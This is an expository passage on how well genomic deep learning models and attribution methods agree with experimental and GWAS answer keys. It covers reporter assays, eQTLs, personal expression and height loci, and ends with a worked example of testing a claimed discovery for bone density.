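Some assays test nearly every possible change in a regulatory element. They are the laboratory counterpart of in-silico mutagenesis. On one such dataset, from the CAGI5 prediction challenge, Avsec and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.57 between the measured effects and AlphaGenome's predictions of accessibility in the matching cell type. Two earlier models, ChromBPNet and Borzoi, did about as well. Combining AlphaGenome's outputs in a regression raised the correlation to 0.65.

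Salomon, Deng and colleagues (2026) provide an independent and harder test in *Massively parallel characterization and predictive modelling of neuronal regulatory variation*. They measured 38,968 single-letter variants in human neurons grown from stem cells, and 1,018 of them (2.6%) had a significant effect. The table shows how well several models separated these variants from the rest. The ROC-AUC is the probability that a variant with an effect ranks above one without. The PR-AUC summarises how many top-ranked variants have an effect.

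| Model | ROC-AUC | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.50 | 0.026 |
| CADD, a general score of how harmful a variant may be | 0.52 | 0.029 |
| Enformer (a predecessor of AlphaGenome) and AlphaGenome | 0.57–0.58 | about 0.034 |
| ChromBPNet trained on the same type of neuron | 0.58 | 0.064 |
| AlphaGenome's sequence encoder with further training on the assay | 0.78 | 0.27 |

The last row helps explain the low scores above it. No model could have reached 0.78 on variants held out from training if the assay had been mostly noise. So AlphaGenome's internal representation of the sequence contains useful information that its standard variant scores do not capture. But the retrained model may also have learned peculiarities of the assay, so its advantage might not hold in natural chromosomes.

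Part of the gap between the two tests comes from their design. Salomon and colleagues averaged the absolute predicted changes over all cell types, which dilutes any effect specific to neurons. Most of their sequences were also barely more active than scrambled DNA, so a mutation had little activity to disrupt. Among variants in elements that did differ from scrambled DNA, the ROC-AUC of Enformer and AlphaGenome rose from about 0.55 in the least active quarter to about 0.72 in the most active. The researchers had used Enformer to choose most of the rare variants, so the results do not show how the models would rank a random sample.

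Models can do better at predicting the direction of a variant's effect. In *Regression convolutional neural network models implicate peripheral immune regulatory variants* (2024), networks trained only on chromatin accessibility predicted whether a variant raises or lowers reporter activity about as well as a network trained on reporter data.

A reporter assay removes a sequence from its surroundings. Salomon and colleagues tested 270-letter stretches of DNA without the distant enhancers and chromosome structure that influence the natural gene, so an effect in the assay may be absent in the body, and vice versa. In their data, variants with significant effects were no more likely than the others to overlap GWAS loci or variants associated with gene expression in the brain. A model could therefore predict this assay's results perfectly and still be poor at finding variants of either kind.

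### Changes made in the chromosome itself

In CRISPR interference experiments, researchers block a regulatory element at its natural position in living cells and measure whether a gene's expression falls. This preserves the surroundings that reporter assays remove, but the resolution is coarser because each guide affects roughly 100 to 1,000 letters of DNA. The experiment therefore identifies an enhancer but not the important letters within it.

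Avsec and colleagues compared AlphaGenome with a collection of such experiments. Without training on them, AlphaGenome linked enhancers to genes more accurately than Borzoi, especially when the enhancer was more than 10,000 letters from the start of the gene. It came within 1% of a model built for this task. Adding AlphaGenome's gradient scores to that model improved it, so the attributions contained information that the model's other inputs lacked. Both AlphaGenome and Borzoi still underestimated the effects of very distant enhancers.

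Larger edits expose more of a model's weaknesses. *Iterative improvement of deep learning models using synthetic regulatory genomics* (2025) tested Enformer on redesigned versions of the region around *Sox2*, a gene active in mouse embryonic stem cells. Researchers had deleted, duplicated, reversed and rearranged parts of a control region that the gene needs. Enformer's predictions did not correlate with measured expression. The predictions did not fall even when the whole control region was missing, which shuts down the real gene.

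Enformer's predictions of accessibility did much better. The sum of these predictions over the control region correlated well with measured expression across 70 designs. Some of this correlation is automatic, because a deleted site cannot add to the sum, and a simple count of the remaining sites might also correlate with expression. In a finer scan, Enformer found two essential parts of the region but missed a third. It also missed the cooperation between two neighbouring elements, whose combined activity is much greater than the sum of their separate activities.

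The choice of output can therefore matter as much as the choice of attribution method. Attributions for the model's expression output would have given the control region almost no importance, while attributions for its accessibility output would have highlighted the region.

The results of virtual experiments also depend on the DNA around the element being tested. When the researchers moved the *Sox2* control region along the simulated chromosome, Enformer predicted almost no effect of distance, although real enhancers activate *Sox2* less from farther away. An earlier analysis of other genes had found a strong effect of distance in the same model. The researchers reproduced that effect using shuffled natural DNA as the background, but for many enhancers it nearly vanished with an artificial background of a different composition. The choice of background therefore affects the results, as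 the choice of baseline does in integrated gradients.

### Variants associated with gene expression

A third kind of answer key comes from measuring both the genomes and the gene expression of the same people. A GWAS of expression finds expression quantitative trait loci (eQTLs), which are variants associated with the activity of a nearby gene, and fine-mapping estimates which of them are causal. This key covers natural variants in real tissues, but fine-mapping is statistical and can pick the wrong variant, as the conflicting results for restless legs syndrome suggest.

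Avsec and colleagues tested AlphaGenome and Borzoi on fine-mapped eQTLs from GTEx, a project that measures expression in many human tissues. AlphaGenome scored 0.80 and Borzoi 0.75 at predicting whether a variant raises or lowers expression, where 0.5 is chance. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects, including their direction, was 0.49 for AlphaGenome and 0.39 for Borzoi. At a threshold where 90% of predicted directions were correct, AlphaGenome covered 41% of the eQTLs and Borzoi 19%.

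Most of AlphaGenome's success comes from predicting the direction of effects. Across 17,675 variants, predicted and observed effects had a rank correlation of 0.50, but this fell to 0.10 when Avsec and colleagues ignored the signs. If positive and negative effects are equally common, a model that gets 83% of the directions right and assigns the sizes at random would also reach 0.50. This is a concern for studies that rank variants by absolute scores, as most of the genotype studies do. The correlation of 0.10 may partly reflect noise in the eQTL estimates, but it gives little support for reading a larger score as a larger effect.

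Finding the causal variant is even harder. AlphaGenome scored 0.68 at distinguishing fine-mapped eQTLs from other variants at a similar distance from the gene, about the same as Borzoi. A random forest trained on AlphaGenome's outputs scored 0.75.

### Differences between people

Another test is to have a model predict each person's gene expression from that person's own genome. This doesn't require deciding beforehand which variant is causal, because the input contains all the variants near the gene. Two studies in 2023 found that the leading models often failed this test.

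Sasse, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking of deep neural networks for predicting personal gene expression*, applied Enformer to the genomes of 839 people whose gene expression in the brain's cortex had been measured. Enformer predicted fairly well which genes are more active than others, with a correlation of 0.58. When it predicted how the expression of a single gene differs between people, the average correlation over 6,825 genes was 0.01. The predictions were significantly correlated with the measurements for 598 genes, but for 195 of these the correlation was negative, meaning Enformer tended to predict higher expression in people who had lower expression. Among 184 genes with a known causal variant, 80 had negative correlations.

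Simple linear regressions trained on other people's genotypes had an average correlation of 0.26 across 1,570 genes, compared with 0.02 for Enformer. The genomes therefore contained information that Enformer did not use correctly.

Sasse and colleagues traced the errors with in-silico mutagenesis. They first checked that adding up the scores of a person's variants reproduced Enformer's prediction. It did for 95% of the genes they examined, so the attributions described the model well and the errors came from the model. Five or fewer variants dominated the predictions for 85% of genes. In genes with negative correlations, these variants nearly always had scores that contradicted the direction of their association with expression. This contradiction is unavoidable for a gene with a single dominant variant, since the prediction simply follows that variant. It is more informative that most of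 the important variants did not lie in recognisable motifs, which suggests that Enformer had not learned a biological mechanism there.

*Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models* (Huang, Shuai and colleagues, 2023) reports the same problem in four models, tested on 3,259 genes in blood cell lines from 421 people. For every model, the correlations between predicted and measured expression across people centred near zero. The models agreed more on the size of these correlations than on their sign. They seemed to detect that a gene had an important variant, but not whether it raised or lowered expression. *Personalized gene expression prediction in the era of deep learning* (2026) attributes the poor results to training data that contain no differences between individuals.

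Newer models predict the wrong direction less often. Shen (2025), in *AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations*, tested 300 genes in GTEx, counting each tissue separately. With Enformer, 55% of 3,430 correlations were negative, compared with 28% with AlphaGenome. Some negative correlations are unavoidable because Shen deliberately included genes whose expression even a regression could not predict from genotypes, and for those genes the sign may be little more than chance. AlphaGenome still did worse overall than regressions and random forests trained on people's genotypes.

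Shen examined the gene *ABI3* more closely and found that models with similar accuracy can have different attributions. The predictions of AlphaGenome and a random forest had nearly the same correlation with measured expression, between 0.44 and 0.46. In-silico mutagenesis gave the same variant the highest score in both models. But the forest also relied on a second variant that had almost no effect on AlphaGenome's predictions, and two others that the forest did not use had moderate scores in AlphaGenome.

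Another approach is to train on personal genomes. In *A scalable approach to investigating sequence-to-function predictions from personal genomes*, Spiro, Tu and colleagues (2026) trained a network on the genomes and brain expression of 689 people. For new people, it predicted the expression of genes from its training set about as well as linear regression did. It also predicted the right direction for *GSTM3*, one of the genes for which Enformer had predicted the wrong one. In-silico mutagenesis now showed that the gene's fine-mapped variant disrupts a motif that lowers expression.

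The improvement did not extend to genes outside the training set, and adding more training genes worsened predictions for the original ones. Spiro and colleagues conclude that the network mainly identified predictive variants and did not learn general rules of regulation. Training on many people also allows LD to make the attributions misleading, as in genotype-based models. The results were better for DNA methylation, a chemical mark on DNA, where training on 100,000 regions slightly improved predictions in new regions.

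### Agreement with known signals and new information

A model can agree with many known signals without adding to what researchers already know. Dey, van de Geijn and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the informativeness of deep learning annotations for human complex diseases*, measured both agreement and added information for two early models, DeepSEA and Basenji, using GWAS results for 41 diseases and other traits.

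For each common SNP, they changed the letter in the model's input and took the absolute change in the prediction, as in silico mutagenesis does. They did this for four markers of active DNA and summarized the results across 127 tissues in two ways, by the average and by the maximum. With two models, this gave 16 annotations, each assigning a number to every SNP.

They then asked whether SNPs with high values account for more of a trait's heritability, the share of its variation that genetic differences explain. Because LD spreads a causal SNP's signal over its neighbours, they used a method called stratified LD score regression:

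$$E[\chi^2_j] = N\sum_c \tau_c\,\ell(j,c) + 1, \qquad \ell(j,c) = \sum_k a_{ck}\,r^2_{jk}$$

Here $\chi^2_j$ is the GWAS chi-square of SNP $j$, $N$ is the number of people, $a_{ck}$ is the value of annotation $c$ at SNP $k$, and $r^2_{jk}$ measures the LD between SNPs $j$ and $k$. If an annotation marks causal SNPs, SNPs in LD with many marked SNPs should have higher chi-squares. The coefficient $\tau_c$ is the heritability that annotation $c$ adds per SNP when the other annotations are in the regression.

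Enrichment is a simpler measure that ignores the other annotations:

$$\text{enrichment} = \frac{\text{share of heritability in the annotated SNPs}}{\text{share of SNPs in the annotation}}$$

Suppose promoters contain 5% of SNPs and 15% of heritability, so their enrichment is 3. If a network marked a random half of the promoter SNPs, the marked SNPs would also have an enrichment of 3. Their coefficient would be zero once the regression included a list of promoters, because the selection within promoters was random.

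All 16 annotations were significantly enriched, on average 1.91-fold for DeepSEA and 2.40-fold for Basenji. But only one, from Basenji, had a significant coefficient after Dey and colleagues included 93 other annotations, such as known regulatory elements and conservation between species. DeepSEA and Basenji also added little to a classifier that used the other annotations to recognise SNPs from published GWAS. Its ROC-AUC rose from 0.762 to 0.766 with DeepSEA and to 0.769 with Basenji.

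Basenji's annotations for blood cells had the largest enrichment, 4.57-fold for 11 blood-related traits, but none had a significant coefficient, so they added no detectable new information. For eight brain-related traits, one Basenji annotation added substantial new information.

Network annotations that are redundant with existing ones can still be correct. When Dey and colleagues removed 11 annotations based on conservation between species, ten of the 16 network annotations became significant. The networks had learned from human data, so they had found some of the same important positions without comparing species. This is good evidence that their scores reflect biology, but it gives little reason to think the scores would lead a geneticist to SNPs that existing annotations miss.

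AlphaGenome is newer than DeepSEA and Basenji and may add more. Avsec and colleagues found that variants with high scores were strongly enriched for likely causal variants compared with matched controls, although strict thresholds missed many causal candidates, especially those from GWAS. As the promoter example shows, such enrichment does not establish that the scores add new information. A better sign is that AlphaGenome and a standard statistical method predicted directions of effect at largely different GWAS loci. AlphaGenome gave a confident direction for at least one variant at 49% of all 18,537 loci, or at 11% with a stricter way of combining the variants at each locus. The confidence thresholds were set to give 80% accuracy on eQTLs, and accuracy at disease loci could be lower.

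### From expression to disease

Results from one cell type may not apply to another. A variant can change expression only in cells with the right transcription factors, and researchers often do not know which cells matter for a disease. Nagai and colleagues point out that models trained on many cell types tend to favour signals common to all of them, which can hide differences between them. ChromBPNet's higher PR-AUC than AlphaGenome's in the neuron assay fits this explanation, although the two models also differ in other ways.

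Even if a model correctly predicts that a variant changes a gene's expression, it may remain unknown whether the gene affects the disease. Avsec and colleagues note that traits also depend on what the gene does, on development and on the environment, and AlphaGenome does not model any of these. For example, the rarer letter of rs17572795 nearly doubled reporter activity in the neuron assay and is associated with a lower risk of Parkinson's disease. But the variant lies in a stretch of about 900,000 letters that people inherit as a single block, so many other variants have the same association. The block is also associated with the expression of at least eight genes. The tested element is not in a region known to be accessible in the brain, so the variant may have no effect on neurons outside the assay.

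## How far known signals can serve as an answer key

Researchers have experimental results for only some features, so they usually check attributions against earlier findings instead. Many treat a good match as evidence that the method works and that its other high-ranking features deserve attention. This argument needs five premises:

- The features in the answer key really are linked to the outcome.
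- The key contains nearly all such features, so a high-ranking feature outside it is an error.
- A worthless ranking would rarely match the key by chance.
- The attributions and the key do not share errors or data.
- A method that finds known signals will also find unknown ones.

Height is a good trait for testing these premises because its answer key is unusually large. Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues (2022), in *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, combined GWAS data from 5.4 million people and found 12,111 SNPs with largely independent associations.

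### What an entry in the key establishes

The associations in the height key are reliable as a group. In 49,160 people from the Estonian Biobank, the estimated effects of these SNPs correlated at 0.93 with the original estimates, although this cohort was too small to confirm most of the associations individually.

Each entry marks a region, and the listed SNP may not be the cause. Yengo and colleagues extend the region 35,000 letters to either side of the SNP, because earlier work predicted a more than 80% chance that the causal variant lies within that distance. Near the gene *ACAN*, 25 listed SNPs lie close together, and part of their signal comes from a stretch of DNA that repeats a different number of times in different people. If a network gives one of these SNPs a high rank, it matches the key even if the repeat is what affects height.

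An entry in the answer key may also hold for only some populations. Each copy of one allele of the SNP rs2463169 is associated with 0.034 standard deviations more height in people of African ancestry, but with almost no difference in Europeans. A network trained on people of African ancestry could correctly rank this SNP highly and still fail a test against a key based on Europeans.

Sometimes the answer key is only an expert's expectation. In an example from Haufe and colleagues, a radiologist trusts a cancer diagnosis because the highlighted tissue looks cancerous. Suppressors would often fail this kind of check, even in an accurate model.

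### How missing entries and chance matches change the score

Suppose that 80% of a method's picks are true and that the key contains half of all true loci. If the method finds listed and unlisted loci equally easily, only 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of its picks will match the key, not counting chance matches. Counting every unmatched pick as false would then give an error rate of 60%, when the actual rate is 20%.

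Chance matches push the score in the other direction. The height SNPs form 7,209 separate regions with an average length of about 90,000 letters, which together cover about 21% of the genome. About a fifth of random positions therefore match. If $\pi$ is the share of picks that are true, $k$ the share of true loci in the key and $c$ the chance of a random match, the measured precision is

$$m = \pi k + (1 - \pi k)\,c$$

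With $\pi = 0.8$, $k = 0.5$ and $c = 0.21$, this gives 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.21, or about 53%. A random ranking would score 21%.

The chance rate also depends on how the analyst defines a match and draws the random picks. The height data give four different rates.

| Random pick | What counts as a match | Share that match |
|---|---|---|
| Any position in the genome | Within 35,000 letters of a listed SNP | 21% |
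| A SNP from the study's panel | Within 35,000 letters of a listed SNP | 27% |
| A SNP from the panel | Genome-wide significance of the SNP itself | 18% |
| A SNP with similar functional annotations to SNPs found in non-European groups | Within 100,000 letters of a SNP from the European analysis | 55% |

With a chance rate of 55%, the method in the example would score 73%. This is only 18 percentage points above what random picks would score, so the result is weaker than 73% alone suggests.

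Both problems change as a key grows. Yengo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier studies and parts of their own data to see how discoveries increase with sample size. The last column of the table applies the formula to one fixed list of picks, 80% of which are true. It treats the full European analysis as complete and estimates each key's completeness as its number of SNPs divided by 9,863.

| Source of the key | People of European ancestry | Independent SNPs | Share of the genome | Measured precision of the same list |
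|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 study | 0.13 million | 240 | 0.5% | 2% |
| 2014 study | 0.24 million | 633 | 1.4% | 6% |
| 2018 study | 0.70 million | 2,794 | 5.8% | 27% |
| 2022 data without the company 23andMe | 1.63 million | 4,867 | 9.7% | 45% |
| 2022 data from 23andMe only | 2.50 million | 7,020 | 13.6% | 63% |
| All 2022 European data | 4.08 million | 9,863 | 18.4% | 84% |

A real method would probably do better against the early keys than this calculation suggests, because it would tend to find the same strong signals as the early studies. But the table shows why precision scores from different years or traits can't be compared.

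An analyst can correct for chance matches by drawing picks at random, but must know how complete the key is to correct for its missing entries. If 53% of picks match the key and 21% would match by chance, nearly all the picks could be true if the key contains 40% of the true loci, but only half could be true if it contains 80%.

For height, the regions in the answer key now account for nearly all of the heritability that common SNPs explain in Europeans. If a model highlights a common SNP outside these regions, that is more likely to be an error than it would have been in 2010. The SNP could still affect height through interactions, because this heritability estimate counts only additive effects.

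### Errors in common

Agreement between two analyses is strong evidence only if they are unlikely to share the same error. Differences in ancestry can bias both a GWAS and a network. A 2019 study, *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank*, compared height effects from UK Biobank with those from GIANT, a consortium that pools many studies. The two sets were highly correlated overall, but GIANT's estimates also followed the main gradient of allele frequencies across Europe. GIANT's estimates had seemed to show strong natural selection on height, but this evidence was much weaker or absent in UK Biobank.

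A second dataset, of siblings, had seemed to confirm the GIANT pattern. Siblings have the same parents, so comparing them should remove the effect of ancestry. However, the researchers who produced the data later found a software error, and the sign of ancestry bias disappeared after they corrected it. The two datasets had therefore agreed partly because each contained an error.

Another 2019 study of the same problem, *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification*, warns that ancestry may subtly affect even genome-wide significant SNPs. Yengo and colleagues tested their own results for this bias and found little.

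Testing new people from the same population may not expose the error. *Demographic history mediates the effect of stratification on polygenic scores* simulated a height-like trait with environmental effects that varied by location. The researchers ran a GWAS on 9,000 people, corrected for 100 measures of ancestry, and used the results to predict the trait in 9,000 others. The prediction errors still followed the geographic pattern of the environmental effects. A network trained on such data could learn the same false pattern and would then agree with the GWAS.

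Laboratory errors can also create a false association that both a GWAS and a network pick up. Suppose a laboratory genotypes 5,000 patients on one machine and 5,000 controls on another. One letter at a SNP has a true frequency of 20% in both groups, but misreadings raise it to 24% in the patients. The expected GWAS chi-square is about 47, well above the threshold of just under 30, and a network can use the same SNP to distinguish patients from controls. Splitting the cohort into random halves would not expose the error, because it would appear in both. Similarly, an association test on the hospital records would have confirmed the misleading link between asthma and survival from pneumonia.

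### Data in common

Even without a systematic error, two analyses of the same people share their chance patterns. For a SNP with no association, the errors of two GWAS of a continuous trait have a correlation of

$$r = \frac{n_{\text{shared}}}{\sqrt{n_1 n_2}}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of people in the two studies. The correlation is 1 if both use the same people and 0 if they have nobody in common. If one study uses 300,000 of the 4.08 million people in the other, it is about 0.27. An attribution ranking adds errors of its own, so it would usually share less with the GWAS. A large published key is therefore a better check than a GWAS of the training data, even if some people are in both.

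Selecting the inputs can create agreement with known signals before training begins. Zhu and colleagues, for example, used a GWAS of the training set to choose the SNPs for DeepGP. Suppose 27% of all SNPs lie in known regions, and a p-value filter keeps 60% of these but only 10% of the rest. Known regions then contain 69% of the remaining SNPs, so even a random ranking of the network's inputs would, on average, place 69% of its top SNPs in known regions. The analyst should therefore draw the random SNPs used for comparison from those that passed the filter.

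### Agreement among attribution methods

Some researchers run several attribution methods and trust the features that rank highly in all of them. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether such agreement predicts causal effects inside GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They took 32,768 features from one layer of the model using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of many features, few of which are active at once.

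They then trained two small classifiers, or probes, one linear and one with a hidden layer, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive. They scored the features with SHAP, integrated gradients, and the gradient multiplied by the difference from a baseline. To measure causal effects, they increased one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and recorded how this changed the probability of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word. The table shows rank correlations for 116 features.

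| Comparison | Linear probe | Probe with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution methods with one another | 1 | 0.42 to 0.80 |
| Size of the score with size of the causal effect | 0.26 | 0.20 to 0.28 |
| Signed score with direction of the causal effect | −0.05 | −0.16 to −0.03 |

The three methods agree perfectly on the linear probe because their formulas are identical in that case, so their agreement is not evidence that any of them identifies causal effects.

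Averaging signed scores explains the results for direction more simply than a failure of SHAP does. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged the scores over 2,000 reviews and took the background reviews from the same collection. A linear model's signed SHAP scores cancel out in such an average, whatever its weights, leaving mostly sampling noise with an arbitrary sign. The probe's weights alone correlated at 0.41 with the direction of the effects. The same noise enters all three methods, so it may also explain part of their agreement for the probe with a hidden layer.

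Scores for single sentences avoid this problem. In a separate test, Xie and Al-Moubayed switched off features that were active in a sentence and compared the effects with that sentence's SHAP scores. The average correlations were still only 0.08 to 0.20 for the size of the effects and 0.09 to 0.14 for their direction.

SHAP may still have described the probes correctly despite these low correlations, because its scores explain a probe while the interventions change GPT-2. A probe can use a feature that GPT-2 hardly uses to predict the next word. Tests of faithfulness also differ in what they require. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) analyses eight such criteria and argues that the idea of faithfulness does not determine which one to use. For example, one criterion requires the scores to predict the change in output after each alteration,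 while another only requires summed scores to track the changes.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also planted known signals by editing sentences. When they added a short clause with a positive or negative word, the features whose activity changed ranked above other features 79% of the time. When they deleted a sentence's only such word, the figure was 52%, close to chance. Most tests with planted signals add something to the data, so a good result may not apply to signals that consist of something missing.

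Disagreement between methods is also hard to interpret. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation was below 0.5 even for methods that people often treat as interchangeable. They argue that disagreement is informative only if the methods use the same baseline and handle missing features the same way, because otherwise the methods measure different things.

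### How a method can earn credit for a discovery

Assuming that the answer key is nearly complete conflicts with the aim of discovering new signals. If researchers count every high-ranking feature outside the key as an error, only a method that finds nothing new can get a perfect score. But if they count all such features as discoveries, no result can count against the method.

Suppose two methods each make 100 picks, and 80 of each method's picks are true. The answer key contains all 80 of the first method's true picks but only 20 of the second's. Leaving aside chance matches, the first method scores 80% and the second scores 20%, even though the second found 60 true signals that nobody knew about.

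A plausible link to the outcome is weak evidence for a new feature, because such links can easily arise by chance. *Interpreting artificial neural networks to detect genome-wide association signals for complex traits* calls the absence of ground truth a fundamental challenge and supports its schizophrenia regions with published links to other brain-related traits. One of these regions contains 18 protein-coding genes. If each gene had an independent 10% chance of a published link to some brain-related trait, the region would have at least one such link 85% of the time.

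Better solutions use evidence that did not influence the original ranking. Researchers can publish a list and check it against later, larger studies, much as Mieth and colleagues checked DeepCOMBI's hits in 2007 data against studies published by 2020. The comparison should include SNPs with similar GWAS results that the network ranked low, because a SNP that narrowly misses the threshold in one GWAS will often pass it in a larger one, whether or not a network has ranked it highly.

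An independent cohort can provide the test sooner. It should differ from the original in ancestry and laboratory procedures, or compare siblings, so it is less likely to repeat the same errors. If it is too small to confirm single SNPs, researchers can still test the list as a whole. In the Estonian data, more than 75% of the height SNPs whose rarer letter has a frequency above 1% had an effect in the expected direction, compared with 50% by chance.

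Matched random sets show how much agreement to expect from a worthless ranking. Yengo and colleagues found that more than 91% of SNPs identified in non-European groups were within 100,000 letters of a European hit, but so were 55% of matched random SNPs, which makes the 91% weaker evidence than it would seem alone. The schizophrenia study compared its SNPs with all the others in the data and found that they ranked in the 99.4th percentile for links to gene activity in the brain. Random regions with the same number of genes would have been a fairer comparison, because a region with many genes has more chances of such a link.

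A linear model with the same inputs, scoring method and cut-off can show which of the new SNPs can be found without a deep network. Planted signals and decoys are most useful when both are in the same training run as the real features. Reynolds and Pan used separate networks for planted SNPs and decoys, so they did not measure both kinds of error in one model. Experiments can then test whether changing a feature has an effect, but they are usually practical only for a short list of features.

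### An invented claim, step by step

Suppose researchers train a network on 200,000 people and report the 100 highest-ranking regions for bone density. Sixty overlap with regions from a published GWAS. The researchers conclude that the network is reliable and that the other 40 regions are new nonlinear effects. Another team could test this claim as follows:

1. **Draw matched random regions.** The team draws random regions from the network's inputs, with similar allele frequencies, LD and numbers of genes. On average, 35 in 100 overlap with the published regions. The formula then suggests that about 38 of the network's 60 matches are real and 22 are due to chance.

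2. **Remove the shared data.** The published GWAS included the same 200,000 people. In a new GWAS without them, the network's overlap falls to 52 and the random overlap to 30, so the estimate of real matches falls from 38 to 31. Some of the drop may come from the smaller size of the new GWAS.

3. **Run a linear model.** The team trains a penalised linear regression on the same inputs and scores it in the same way. Its top 100 include 25 of the network's 40 new regions. These may be real, but finding them did not require a deep network. Only 15 regions are left as candidates for nonlinear effects.

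4. **Add planted signals and decoys.** The team retrains the network with both. It recovers most of the planted additive signals but only 2 of 50 interacting pairs. For every 100 real regions at the top of the ranking, there are 12 decoy regions. About 12 of the network's 100 regions may therefore be noise, and many of these could be among the 15. Interactions of the planted strength are an unlikely explanation for most of the 15, because the network rarely finds them.

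5. **Test another cohort.** The team tests the 15 regions in people from another country, genotyped by a different laboratory. The test allows any pattern of effects across zero, one and two copies of a letter, and each real effect has a 70% chance of passing after correction for 15 tests. If all 15 effects were real, 10 or 11 should pass, but only 4 do. This suggests that about 6 of the 15 are real, though the team can confidently name only 4.

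6. **Check for nonlinearity.** In three of these four regions, a straight line fits the effect as well as the more flexible model. In the fourth, only people with two copies differ from the rest. The claim of 40 new nonlinear effects has shrunk to four new associations, one of which appears to be recessive.

7. **Do an experiment.** The team changes the most likely causal letter in the fourth region in bone-forming cells, and the activity of a nearby gene falls. This is evidence that the variant affects the gene in those cells. Whether it also affects bone density would need further experiments.
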